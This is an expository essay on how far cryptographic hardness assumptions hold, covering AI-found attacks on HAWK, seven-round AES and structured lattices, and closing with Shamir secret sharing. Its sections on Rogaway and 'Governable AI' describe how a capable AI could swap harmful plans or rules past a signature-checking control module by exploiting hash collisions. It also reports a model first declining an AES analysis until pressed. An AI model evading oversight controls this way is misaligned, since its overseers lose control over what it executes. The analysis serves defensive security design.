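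The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that any algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula made of three-part clauses, needs time exponential in the number of variables. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a subexponential-time algorithm for 3-SAT. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported at the time that the proof had passed a check in Lean, a language for verifying proofs by computer, but that a group of outside experts including Impagliazzo had yet to examine it.

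This does not help an attacker much. A search for a 128-bit key in AES, the standard cipher, can be written as a formula of this kind, but the formula needs tens of thousands of variables because most steps of the cipher add more. A running time that is subexponential in that many variables can still be far more than 2¹²⁸. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems.

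Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far", but a week later Fortnow told readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. The timing matters less for cryptography than it seems, because a proof of P ≠ NP would rule out Algorithmica but not Heuristica or Pessiland, where no cipher with a short key is secure.

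Some quantum schemes may not even need P ≠ NP. Ji, Liu and Song (2018), in *Pseudorandom Quantum States*, described states that anyone with a short key can prepare but no feasible quantum computer can tell from random ones. The argument that P = NP breaks everything does not apply to them directly, because an NP problem takes ordinary bits as input, and an attacker cannot in general write down an unknown quantum state as bits. Kretschmer, Qian, Sinha and Tal (2023), in *Quantum Cryptography in Algorithmica*, constructed a function such that, when all algorithms can consult it, P = NP but pseudorandom states remain secure against an attacker who gets a single copy.

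Other researchers have shown how to build commitments from such states, so that one party can fix a choice now and reveal it later. These schemes require quantum hardware, and the setting is artificial. The result shows that a standard kind of proof cannot derive one-way functions from these states, but it does not prove that secure schemes of this kind exist in our world.

### Hardness proofs for weaker attackers

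Researchers can prove some problems hard if they restrict the attacker enough. Johan Håstad's *One-Way Permutations in NC⁰* (1987) gives a short example. The function replaces each bit in a row with the sum of that bit and the next (counting 1 + 1 as 0) and leaves the last bit unchanged, so 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 1.

Each output bit depends on at most two input bits, so computing the function takes almost no work. To recover the first bit of the original, an attacker has to add up the whole output modulo 2; for example, 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 gives 1. In the 1980s mathematicians proved that polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot do this for a long row of bits if the number of layers stays fixed however long the row is. The function is therefore one-way against these circuits, without any hardness assumption.

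*Fine-Grained Cryptography* (Degwekar, Vaikuntanathan and Vasudevan, 2016) builds on this kind of result to construct shared-key encryption and hash functions that fixed-depth circuits can compute but no polynomial-size fixed-depth circuit can break. The proof is unconditional, meaning that it relies on no unproven hardness claims. The schemes are not information-theoretically secure, though, because that would require them to withstand unlimited computing power. Any phone could break them at once, because it can add up a row of bits one after another.

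Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture also concerns a restricted kind of computation. An algebraic circuit can only add and multiply, starting from variables and constants. It cannot use the individual digits of a number, and its sequence of operations cannot depend on the results. The determinant of an n × n matrix has circuits of polynomial size. The permanent is the same sum with all the minus signs changed to plus signs, so for a 2 × 2 matrix ad − bc becomes ad + bc. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no circuits of polynomial size. VP is the class of polynomials with small circuits, and VNP is a class that contains VP and has the permanent among its hardest members. The conjecture is usually written VP ≠ VNP.

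Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof by an AI model on 23 November 2026. According to Aaronson, Anthropic's shows that the circuits need size at least exp(Ω((log n)^{4/3})), and OpenAI's gives the same bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but they grow slowly. The Ω hides an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1, and the exponential and logarithm were both to base 2, Anthropic's bound for a matrix with 1,024 rows would be about 3 million operations, or three for each entry, while the best known method takes around 2¹⁰²⁴ operations.

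Both companies supplied Lean proofs. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a note in Anthropic's repository: "No human mathematician has checked the proof." A Lean check is strong evidence that the conclusion follows, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what Valiant meant. Aaronson assumes that proofs released by these companies are correct unless he hears otherwise.

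Even if both proofs are correct, they do not make any cipher more secure. Anthropic's paper, as quoted by NDTV, settles VP versus VNP but leaves P versus NP open. Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP rose by one percentage point. Attackers can read digits and make choices, operations that algebraic circuits lack, and widely used ciphers do not depend on the permanent.

The proofs do remove one way in which cryptography could have failed. Peter Bürgisser showed in *Cook's versus Valiant's Hypothesis* (2000) that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, VP = VNP would imply small circuits for every problem in NP. An attacker with those circuits could have broken every computational scheme in the table.

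### How much energy a search takes

An attacker's hardware is easier to bound than its mathematical knowledge, because thermodynamics limits how far an ordinary computer can count with a given amount of energy. In *Applied Cryptography*, Bruce Schneier (1996) calculated how far a computer could count with the Sun's entire output for a year. A machine that changes one bit irreversibly must spend about kT of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 3.2 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, kT is 4.4 × 10⁻²³ joules. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, which is enough for 2.7 × 10⁵⁶ bit changes, or about 2¹⁸⁷.

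Capturing all the sun's energy for a year could drive a counter through 2¹⁸⁷ values at one bit change each, leaving no energy to test keys. Counting to 2²⁵⁶ would take 2⁶⁹ times as long, around 590 billion billion years. The modern form of the limit on energy per bit change includes a factor of about 0.7, which barely changes the answer.

The same calculation is much less reassuring for 128-bit keys. Changing 2¹²⁸ bits at this limit takes about 4 terawatt-hours, roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces in six months. Real computers use vastly more energy than this minimum, which is what protects a 128-bit key. Computers that never erase information could in principle avoid the limit, though nobody has built a useful one. A large quantum computer running Grover's search algorithm would need only about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit key, but those steps would have to run largely one after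 another, so the search would be hard to speed up by adding machines.

### Human ignorance

The energy calculation applies only to an attacker who tries keys one by one. A cipher that adds the same 256-bit key to every block of a message has 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, and no machine could try them all. But an attacker who knows one block of the message can subtract it from the corresponding ciphertext block to get the key.

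Nobody knows such a trick for better ciphers. In *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, Phillip Rogaway (2006) asked how a theorem could use this kind of ignorance. He considered hash functions such as SHA-256. A short program that prints two files with the same SHA-256 output (a collision) must exist, although nobody knows how to write it. A theorem that begins "if no feasible algorithm finds a collision" therefore rests on a false assumption.

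Rogaway's answer was to make the reduction explicit and leave out any claim about which algorithms exist. Suppose the evaluator approves plans by signing their SHA-256 hashes, and the executor runs any plan whose hash carries a valid signature. A planner could get a harmless plan approved and then submit a harmful one with the same hash. Anyone who saved both plans would have a collision in SHA-256. The theorem gives the exact steps that turn a successful swap into a collision, so whoever can cheat this way, without forging a signature, must know a collision. Whether anyone knows one is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

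The evidence that human attackers cannot find a collision is that cryptographers have tried since 2001 and have not published one. This is much weaker evidence about a planner more capable than they are. Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, thinks it would be "astonishing" luck if every protocol now in use survived AI mathematicians unharmed. OpenAI and Anthropic said in December 2026 that weaknesses their researchers had found with unreleased models had always been present in the underlying mathematics, according to HuffPost Greece's *Πρωτοφανής κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI* (2026).

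Rogaway's approach still helps reviewers who face such a planner. If they keep every plan they approve and every plan the executor runs, their records will contain the collision after a swap. They could then stop using the hash function, but the harmful plan would already have run.

### The claim that only exhaustive search remains

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system meant to stay secure against an AI with "infinite intelligence" and the worst possible intentions. The AI can only send commands to a separate module, which checks them against a list of rules and passes on those that comply. Digital signatures stop the AI from replacing the module or the rules. Wang and colleagues argue that, if the hardness assumptions hold and the keys stay secret, even such an AI can break the cryptography only by trying every key. Their argument has five premises, some of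 them unstated.

| Premise | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| Breaking the scheme would solve a hard problem | A mistake in the reduction, or an attack that the security definition leaves out |
| No feasible algorithm solves that problem | A fast algorithm that nobody has found yet |
| The AI never gets hold of the secret keys | A leak, a theft, or a key generated by software that the AI wrote |
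| An attacker who cannot solve the problem quickly has to try every key | Any method that is slow but still faster than trying every key |
| Nobody can try 2²⁵⁶ keys | Nothing in known physics |

Wang and colleagues spend most of their effort on the last premise, which is the safest. They correctly calculate that if each of 8 billion people contributed a 128-core computer that tested a key on every clock cycle, the search would take about 1.88 × 10⁵⁵ seconds on average.

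An attacker does not have to try every key to break a system based on factoring, discrete logarithms or elliptic curves. The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶, and breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key, which depends on factoring, takes roughly 2¹¹². Both are still too many steps to carry out, so these attacks do not make the systems insecure. The usual hardness assumptions support the claim that such systems are infeasible to break, but not the stronger claim that an attacker must try every key.

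An unknown algorithm would break the premise that the problem is hard. Wang and colleagues state this condition, but it fits badly with the attacker they describe, who can "compute optimal attack strategies". If a fast way to factor large numbers exists, an attacker with infinite intelligence knows it, even if no human does. Against such an attacker, the guarantee holds only if no fast algorithm exists, which nobody has proved.

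SHA-256 is a clearer case, because we know that the fast program exists. An infinitely intelligent AI could write down two files with the same output without doing any search. If the signing terminal signs SHA-256 outputs, as many signature schemes do, the AI could give its operators a harmless set of rules to sign and later replace it with a harmful one with the same output. The AI cannot write down a secret key in the same way, because the operators choose the key at random and the AI does not know their choice.

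Designers can reduce this exposure. Signatures need only a one-way function, and in 2024 NIST standardised SLH-DSA, a scheme that relies on hash functions alone. A fast factoring algorithm would not affect it. The signer also mixes a fresh random value into the hash of each document, so two files that the AI prepared in advance to have the same hash would almost certainly no longer match. The AI would have to find a second file with a matching hash after seeing the random value, and nobody has proved that this is hard.

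## How hardness assumptions have failed, with and without AI

A cryptographic scheme can fail because the problem it relies on is easier than people thought, because its keys are too short to withstand attackers' hardware, or because its code contains a mistake. Longer keys and software patches usually fix the last two. In the first case, users may have to abandon the scheme.

### SIKE

SIKE was a public-key scheme for agreeing on a secret key, designed to withstand quantum computers. It grew out of a 2011 design and entered NIST's competition for post-quantum standards in 2017. In July 2022 NIST advanced it to a fourth round of study. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published a program that recovered the secret key of the smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. It broke the largest version within a day.

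The secret in SIKE was a route through a network of elliptic curves. In the smallest version, one user's route had 137 steps with three choices at each, which gives 3¹³⁷, or about 2²¹⁷, possible routes. The public key contained the curve where the route ended and the images of two known points, meaning the points to which the route mapped them. The two users needed these images to arrive at the same key.

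Castryck and Decru combined those points with a theorem that Ernst Kani had proved in 1997. This let them test a guess about the first few steps without knowing the rest, then move on to the next step. Checking one step at a time takes hundreds of guesses instead of 2²¹⁷. The running time grows so slowly with the length of the route that longer keys could not make the scheme secure.

The general problem of finding a route between two given curves was not broken. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) includes SQIsign, a signature scheme that relies on this problem and does not publish the extra points. Its designers now use Kani's theorem to make it faster.

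### HAWK

HAWK was a signature scheme, also meant to resist quantum computers, based on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and many different sets of arrows describe the same grid. On squared paper, steps along the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reach every corner, and so can steps along (3, 1) and (2, 1). A HAWK signer picks a secret set of arrows for an ordinary grid and publishes only their lengths and the angles between them. For (3, 1) and (2, 1), the published numbers would be the squared lengths, 10 and 5, and the product 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, which fixes the angle. Anyone who finds arrows that fit the published numbers can sign in the signer's name. This is easy to do by hand in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use, has 1,024 dimensions.

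Experts had come close to breaking HAWK. In 2024 researchers found a symmetry that broke the assumption behind its original security proof, and the designers revised the assumption to account for it. Then van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that an attacker who knew a further symmetry of the lattice could halve the scheme's bits of security. Nobody knew of such a symmetry, and NIST advanced HAWK to the third round in May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation.

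Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, found the missing symmetry. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. The researcher in charge was not a lattice specialist and mostly gave advice on project management. One copy of the model rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

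The attack on HAWK starts by reversing the sign of every second number in the secret vectors, which are long rows of whole numbers. This produces a second set of vectors, and a table of whole numbers, V, converts one set into the other. Straznickas and Weis show in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that an attacker can write down equations for V using only the public key. For HAWK-512, the solutions form a new lattice with 512 dimensions instead of 1,024, and V is one of its 514 shortest vectors. A test on odd and even numbers leaves only V and its negative, and van Gent and Pulles's method turns either one into a working key.

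The attacker's main cost is finding the shortest vectors in a lattice, which gets exponentially harder as the dimension grows. The new attack roughly halves the dimension in which the attacker has to search:

| Version | Dimension, old attack | Dimension, new attack | Cost, old attack | Cost, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
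| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

HAWK-256's costs are in larger units of work than those in the other two rows, which are in logic gates. On these estimates, the attack lowers the exponents by 28% to 41%, although Anthropic says it cuts HAWK's key strength in half. This reduction still disqualified HAWK-512, because NIST's lowest security category requires an attack to take about as much work as searching for a 128-bit AES key, which NIST estimates at 2¹⁴³ gates.

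HAWK-256 was only a practice target for attackers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's program takes an expected 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server to recover a HAWK-256 key, and that NIST's reference software accepts signatures made with the recovered key. The two larger versions remain impractical to attack. The designers still withdrew HAWK on 29 July 2026, a day after Anthropic published the attack, because doubling the parameters would have made the scheme uncompetitive. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* confirms the withdrawal.

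New mathematics made HAWK's parameters too small without making the underlying problem easy. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), the HAWK designer Léo Ducas says the team pushed for maximum efficiency and went "one step too far". Falcon, a related lattice signature scheme that NIST is standardising, does not have this weakness.

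The model made a real contribution, but it built on a nearly complete human attack. Van Gent thinks he and Pulles were one modest step away from completing it, and a person reached similar results later the same week. However, NIST's reviewers had studied van Gent and Pulles's work and still advanced the scheme.

### Seven rounds of AES

AES encrypts data by scrambling it in repeated rounds, 10 of them for a 128-bit key. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview improved the best attack on seven rounds, which dated from 2013.

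In this kind of attack, the attacker first builds an enormous table of partial calculations, then looks up values computed from encrypted data. The older method had to try 256 possible values at one stage before searching the table. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker needs only one search. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some other improvements the attack is 200 to 800 times faster overall.

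That lowers the exponent by only 8 to 10. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), the attack still takes 2⁸⁹ cipher operations. The attacker must also get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choosing under the same key. At 16 bytes each, these blocks total about 6 × 10³² bytes, more than a billion times the data the world generates in a year. The attack does not work against the full ten rounds.

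Nobody has run the attack from start to finish. Anthropic's code recovers the 24-bit key of a miniature cipher, measures the separate parts of the real attack and extrapolates from them. The model found the main idea after three days, but two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, took nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct. The HAWK attack was far easier to check because anyone can run the program and see whether the key works.

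At first the model declined to try, responding that AES was the most-studied block cipher in existence and that there was nothing easy to find. It made progress only after a researcher told it several times to look for something new. A report that an AI model found no weakness is therefore weak evidence that none exists, unless it also describes how thoroughly the model searched.

Anthropic also reports a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted texts and takes under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best earlier attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of texts. On 20 July, eight days before Anthropic announced these attacks, researchers from the company and several universities released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. Five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in its easier tier and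 between six and twelve full-strength schemes in the next tier.

### Computing power and faulty code

Factoring RSA-896, a 270-digit number for which RSA Laboratories once offered $75,000, required computing power but no new method. The best known algorithm for factoring numbers of this size, the number field sieve, dates from around 1990. By the standard formula for how its running time grows, RSA-896 takes about seven times as much work as the 829-bit number that set the record in 2020. A 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896.

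Users can plan for this kind of progress by estimating decades in advance when a key length will become unsafe and choosing a longer one. SIKE's users would have had no such warning, because every published attack was infeasible until one appeared that took an hour.

Mistakes in code are more common than either, and AI models find many of them. Before the HAWK attack, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, all caused by incorrect implementations of sound algorithms. In September 2026 researchers turned to the candidates in NGCC, China's competition for new cryptographic standards. *NGCC Round 1* (Ivezic 2026) counts 104 public findings in three days. An AI-assisted sweep found code bugs on the first day, and on the second day other researchers broke five of the designs outright. Designers can correct code bugs and resubmit, but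 rewriting the code does not fix a broken design.

### The lattice papers of 30 November

NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, both rely on lattices. They hide a secret list of numbers in a large system of equations, each with a small random error in its answer. Without the errors, school algebra would recover the secret.

In an unstructured scheme, every coefficient in the equations is random and independent. In a structured scheme, a few rows of random numbers generate all the others by a fixed pattern. The smallest version of ML-KEM, for example, generates a table of 262,144 numbers from 1,024. This structure makes the scheme faster and shortens its public keys to 800 bytes, compared with 9,616 for FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme of similar strength. However, an attacker may be able to exploit the pattern.

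On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published several papers on lattices, including a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure of certain lattice problems to solve them in quasi-polynomial time. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For illustration, running times of n^(log₂ n) and 2^(n/4), where n measures the size of the structured blocks, both equal 2⁶⁴ at n = 256. At n = 1,024, the first is 2¹⁰⁰ and the second is 2²⁵⁶.

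The true formula has a much larger exponent. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which had two weeks' advance notice, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The assessment calls the attack's complexity "galactic". The attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Existing attacks on these versions are also impractical but need far fewer operations.

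The algorithm's advantage also does not directly extend to larger keys in these standards. The advantage appears as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by using more blocks. The exponent of the new algorithm's running time grows with the number of blocks, so adding blocks still makes the attack much harder.

CIRG nonetheless expects others to improve the attack soon, and considers its effect on real key sizes an open question. It also mentions separate attacks that run on ordinary computers, use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and take slightly less than exponential time on structured lattices.

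Unstructured lattices fared better. Anthropic told the group that it had found no improved attack on them, quantum or classical, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG counts this as "meaningful evidence" for their security. The strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the search, as the AES episode shows.

### The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic have not described

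On 2 December the NSA told operators of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that operators should list every public-key algorithm in use, move web connections to the current version of the protocol that secures them, and decide what to do about equipment that nobody can update. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that they should isolate and monitor any system they cannot fix immediately.

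The NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said jointly that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use. That statement would still be accurate if a well-funded attacker could break a few valuable targets. The NSA's own release described the AI discoveries, alongside quantum computing, as a "significant threat".

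In early December, OpenAI published a joint statement with Anthropic saying that researchers at the two companies, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported these to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. According to the companies, the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public.

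Neither company has said which systems the weaknesses affect, how much faster they make an attack, or whether anyone has used them to break a real key. The recommended remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, which mainly means replacing RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves, so the weaknesses probably affect one or more of these.

The companies' actions suggest that they take the findings seriously. Both had planned to migrate their own systems several years from now, but they now aim to do so in the first half of 2027, with critical systems moving sooner. They have also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are strengthening safeguards to stop their models, including those they use internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The internal safeguards could also limit what the companies' own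 researchers do.

### How far confidence should fall

The alarm over these events may have been overblown. Nobody has published a practical attack on a widely used system. HAWK was only a candidate, the AES attack covers seven of ten rounds, and the lattice algorithm needs a quantum computer far beyond any that could be built. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* quotes Anthropic's disclaimer that its lattice results have no practical consequences for current security systems. Public competitions also worked as intended for SIKE and HAWK, since both failed before anyone adopted them as standards.

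Confidence in a whole family of schemes can reasonably fall before anyone has a practical attack. Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the long-run mathematics of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Long-run security matters to someone sending a medical record that must stay private for fifty years, because an eavesdropper can store the encrypted record now and decrypt it if someone finds a better algorithm. A signature on a software update is less exposed, because the user checks it once, soon after receiving it, and the signer can switch to another scheme before the next update.

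The evidence also differs between symmetric ciphers and public-key schemes. Green argues that ciphers such as AES are deliberately messy, which leaves attackers little structure to exploit. Public-key schemes need a hard problem with a secret shortcut, and people have found only a handful of such problems, each with a neat structure. The published attacks on SIKE, HAWK and structured lattices all exploited structure that designers had included to make the schemes work or run efficiently.

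On this evidence, confidence in structured lattices should fall somewhat, and confidence in unstructured ones should rise a little. AES has hardly been weakened. Confidence in RSA and elliptic curves should fall the most, because two companies say they have found weaknesses in deployed cryptography and the government wants users to leave these systems sooner. Both systems were already due for replacement because a large quantum computer would break them.

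The attack on HAWK also weakens "years of review" as an argument for security. HAWK survived two rounds of expert scrutiny over two years, and then an AI model finished an attack in 60 hours using techniques already in the literature. Two years of a competition may include only a few months of concentrated work by the handful of people who know the subject well. Green thinks that even old problems like RSA have been studied by too few people for anyone to be certain that no better attack exists.

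### Hybrids, agility and hash-based signatures

A hybrid scheme runs two methods of key agreement and hashes both results into a single key. An eavesdropper who can break only one method still lacks an input to the hash. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE in real web connections, paired with an elliptic-curve scheme. An attack broke SIKE three years later, but the elliptic-curve scheme still protected any recordings of those connections.

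If two schemes each have a 5% chance of failing over the next twenty years, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. Independence is doubtful when one AI model can attack both. Many browsers now pair an elliptic curve with ML-KEM. If the undisclosed weaknesses turn out to affect elliptic curves, connections that use this pairing will depend mainly on ML-KEM. CIRG therefore recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, choosing the highest security level that each application can support, and standardising more diverse designs even if they are slower.

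Agility means building systems so that an operator can replace one algorithm without replacing everything around it. This limits the damage from a new attack, but only for messages sent after the change. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Agility also creates a risk, because a server that accepts several algorithms may accept a weak one. In 2015 researchers described the FREAK attack, which downgraded web connections to 512-bit RSA keys that many servers still accepted, long after the US export rules behind those keys had lapsed.

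For signatures, users can fall back on SLH-DSA, the hash-based standard. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* reports that the lattice attack does not affect it. But SLH-DSA signatures are at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA.

Public-key encryption has no comparable fallback. To break the best known scheme that uses only hash functions, which Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, an eavesdropper must do roughly the square of the honest users' work. If the users each do 2³⁰ steps, the eavesdropper needs about 2⁶⁰, which a well-funded attacker could manage.

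The migration will take years in any case. Biometric Update reports that high-value US federal systems must migrate key agreement by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has kept its 2035 target for completing the transition.

### The case for more testing

Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote the 1984 definition of secure encryption with Micali, thinks that AI labs should attack cryptography more (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that confidence in a scheme should come from its surviving determined attacks, and that AI could help find the true limits of what an attacker can do. She supports coordinating with governments before disclosing an attack on a deployed system, but opposes slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories would make the same discoveries. She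 co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in encryption.

Her argument is strongest for schemes not yet deployed. An attack on a candidate, as with HAWK, disappoints its designers but saves its future users from harm. The same research on a deployed system creates a secret that someone could steal before users have migrated. CBS News raises this risk, given that AI companies have themselves proved vulnerable to hackers. If a rival is likely to find the attack within a year or two anyway, the warning is probably worth the risk, but outsiders cannot judge how close rivals are.

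Testing also builds little confidence if only the successful attacks become public. CIRG asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A company could publish most of this about unstructured lattices or AES without helping an attacker, and it would let other cryptographers judge how thoroughly a scheme had been tested.

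## Joint computation with an honest majority

A group can compute a joint result from private inputs without relying on any problem being hard to solve, provided that enough of its members are honest. The salary protocol does this for a sum, but Ana, Ben and Clara cannot use it to find out who earns the most, because comparing numbers takes multiplication as well as addition. Any function that a computer can evaluate can be broken down into AND and NOT operations on bits. The AND of two bits is their product, and the NOT of a bit b is 1 − b. A group that can add and multiply secrets without seeing them can therefore compute any such function.

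### Shamir's secret sharing

In the salary protocol, each number is split into three pieces, and nobody can recover it without all three. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a more flexible method, in which the designer chooses how many pieces are enough to recover the number.

Suppose Ana wants to share the number 7 so that any two parties can recover it but no single party can. All arithmetic is modulo 11. She picks a random slope between 0 and 10, say 3, and draws the line f(x) = 7 + 3x, whose value at x = 0 is her secret. She keeps f(1) = 10, sends f(2) = 13 mod 11 = 2 to Ben, and sends f(3) = 16 mod 11 = 5 to Clara. The numbers 10, 2 and 5 are called shares.

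Clara knows that the line passes through 5 at x = 3. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 9, because 3 × 9 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. If the secret were 1, the slope would have to be 5. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and Ana was equally likely to pick any slope, so Clara's share gives her no information about the secret, however much she computes. If Ben and Clara cooperate, they can see that the line rises by 3, from 2 to 5, between their shares. Going back two steps from Ben's share gives the secret, 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

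To protect a secret against t colluding parties, the dealer (the party who hands out the shares) uses a random polynomial of degree t, meaning its highest power of x is xᵗ, with the secret as its constant term. Any t + 1 points determine the polynomial, but t points are equally consistent with every possible secret. Cramer, Damgård and Nielsen (2009), in *Multiparty Computation, an Introduction*, give an example with five parties and t = 2. The polynomial 7 + 4x + x², evaluated modulo 11 at x = 1 to 5, gives the shares 1, 8, 6, 6 and 8, and any three of them are enough to recover the secret, 7.

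### Adding and multiplying shares

Ben now shares his own secret, 2, with the line g(x) = 2 + 5x. Each party then adds its two shares, and separately multiplies them:

| | Secret | Ana (x = 1) | Ben (x = 2) | Clara (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 7 + 3x | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| g(x) = 2 + 5x | 2 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Sum of the shares | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Product of the shares | 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The sums lie on the line 9 + 8x, so the parties now hold shares of 9 without having exchanged a message.

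The products lie on f(x) × g(x), which is 3 + 8x + 4x² after wrapping round. At x = 0 it equals 3, which is what 7 × 2 = 14 leaves. The three parties can recover this value as

3 × 4 − 3 × 2 + 8 = 14, which leaves 3.

The weights 3, −3 and 1 work for every curve of degree 2 or less. Applied to the values of 1, x and x² at the three points, they give 1, 0 and 0, which are the values of those terms at x = 0.

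Two parties could not have done this, because a curve of degree 2 can pass through Ana's 4 and Ben's 2 and still take any value at x = 0. In general, multiplying two polynomials of degree t gives one of degree 2t, which takes 2t + 1 points to determine. The protocol therefore needs n ≥ 2t + 1, or equivalently t < n/2.

### Bringing the degree back down

The parties cannot simply continue with the shares 4, 2 and 8, because multiplying by a third secret would give a polynomial of degree 3. Determining that polynomial takes four points, and there are only three parties.

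If the parties announced 4, 2 and 8 to reveal the result, they would also leak information about the secrets. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988) point out in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* that the product curve is not random, because it always splits into two factors. From the three numbers, Clara could work out the whole curve and find that it is zero at x = 4 and x = 5. Ana's line must be zero at one of these points and Ben's at the other. Clara also holds a point on each line, so she could narrow the secrets down to either 7 and 2 or 9 and 4. The result alone would have left her with ten possible pairs.

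Ben-Or and his co-authors hide the curve by adding random curves that are zero at x = 0, and then cut off the terms above degree t. Cramer and colleagues do both jobs in one step:

1. Each party treats its product as a new secret and shares it with a fresh random line. Say Ana uses 4 + 6x, Ben 2 + x and Clara 8 + 9x.
2. Ana now holds 10, 3 and 6, one from each line. Ben holds 5, 4 and 4, and Clara holds 0, 5 and 2.
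3. Each party combines its three numbers with the weights 3, −3 and 1. Ana gets 5, Ben 7 and Clara 9.

These lie on the line 3 + 2x, so the parties hold ordinary shares of the product and can multiply again. Because the slope of the new line combines everyone's random slopes, one honest party is enough to make it unpredictable to the others.

Additions require no communication, but each multiplication requires every party to send a message to every other party, which takes six messages for three parties and 90 for ten.

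A semi-honest Clara sees one point on each random line until the end, when Ana and Ben send her their shares of the result. If the result is 3 and her own share is 9, she could have worked out that theirs are 5 and 7 without receiving them. She could therefore have produced everything in her records from her own input and the result, which is what a simulation proof has to establish.

### When corrupted parties lie

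Malicious parties can send false shares. Suppose Ana and Ben later send Clara their shares of Ana's secret, but Ben sends 3 instead of 2. Clara can see that the shares 10, 3 and 5 do not lie on one line, but she cannot tell who lied. Her own share and Ana's give 7 as the secret, while hers and Ben's give 10.

Adding a fourth party, Dan, solves the problem. His share is f(4) = 19, which is 8 modulo 11. The points from Ana, Clara and Dan lie on one line, and no line through Ben's false point contains more than two of the four points. Clara takes the line with three points and gets 7. In general, the true polynomial agrees with at least n − t of the shares. If a different polynomial of degree at most t also agreed with at least n − t shares, the two would agree on at least n − 2t of them. Two different polynomials of degree at most t can agree on at most t points, so the shares determine the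 true polynomial if n − 2t > t, or t < n/3.

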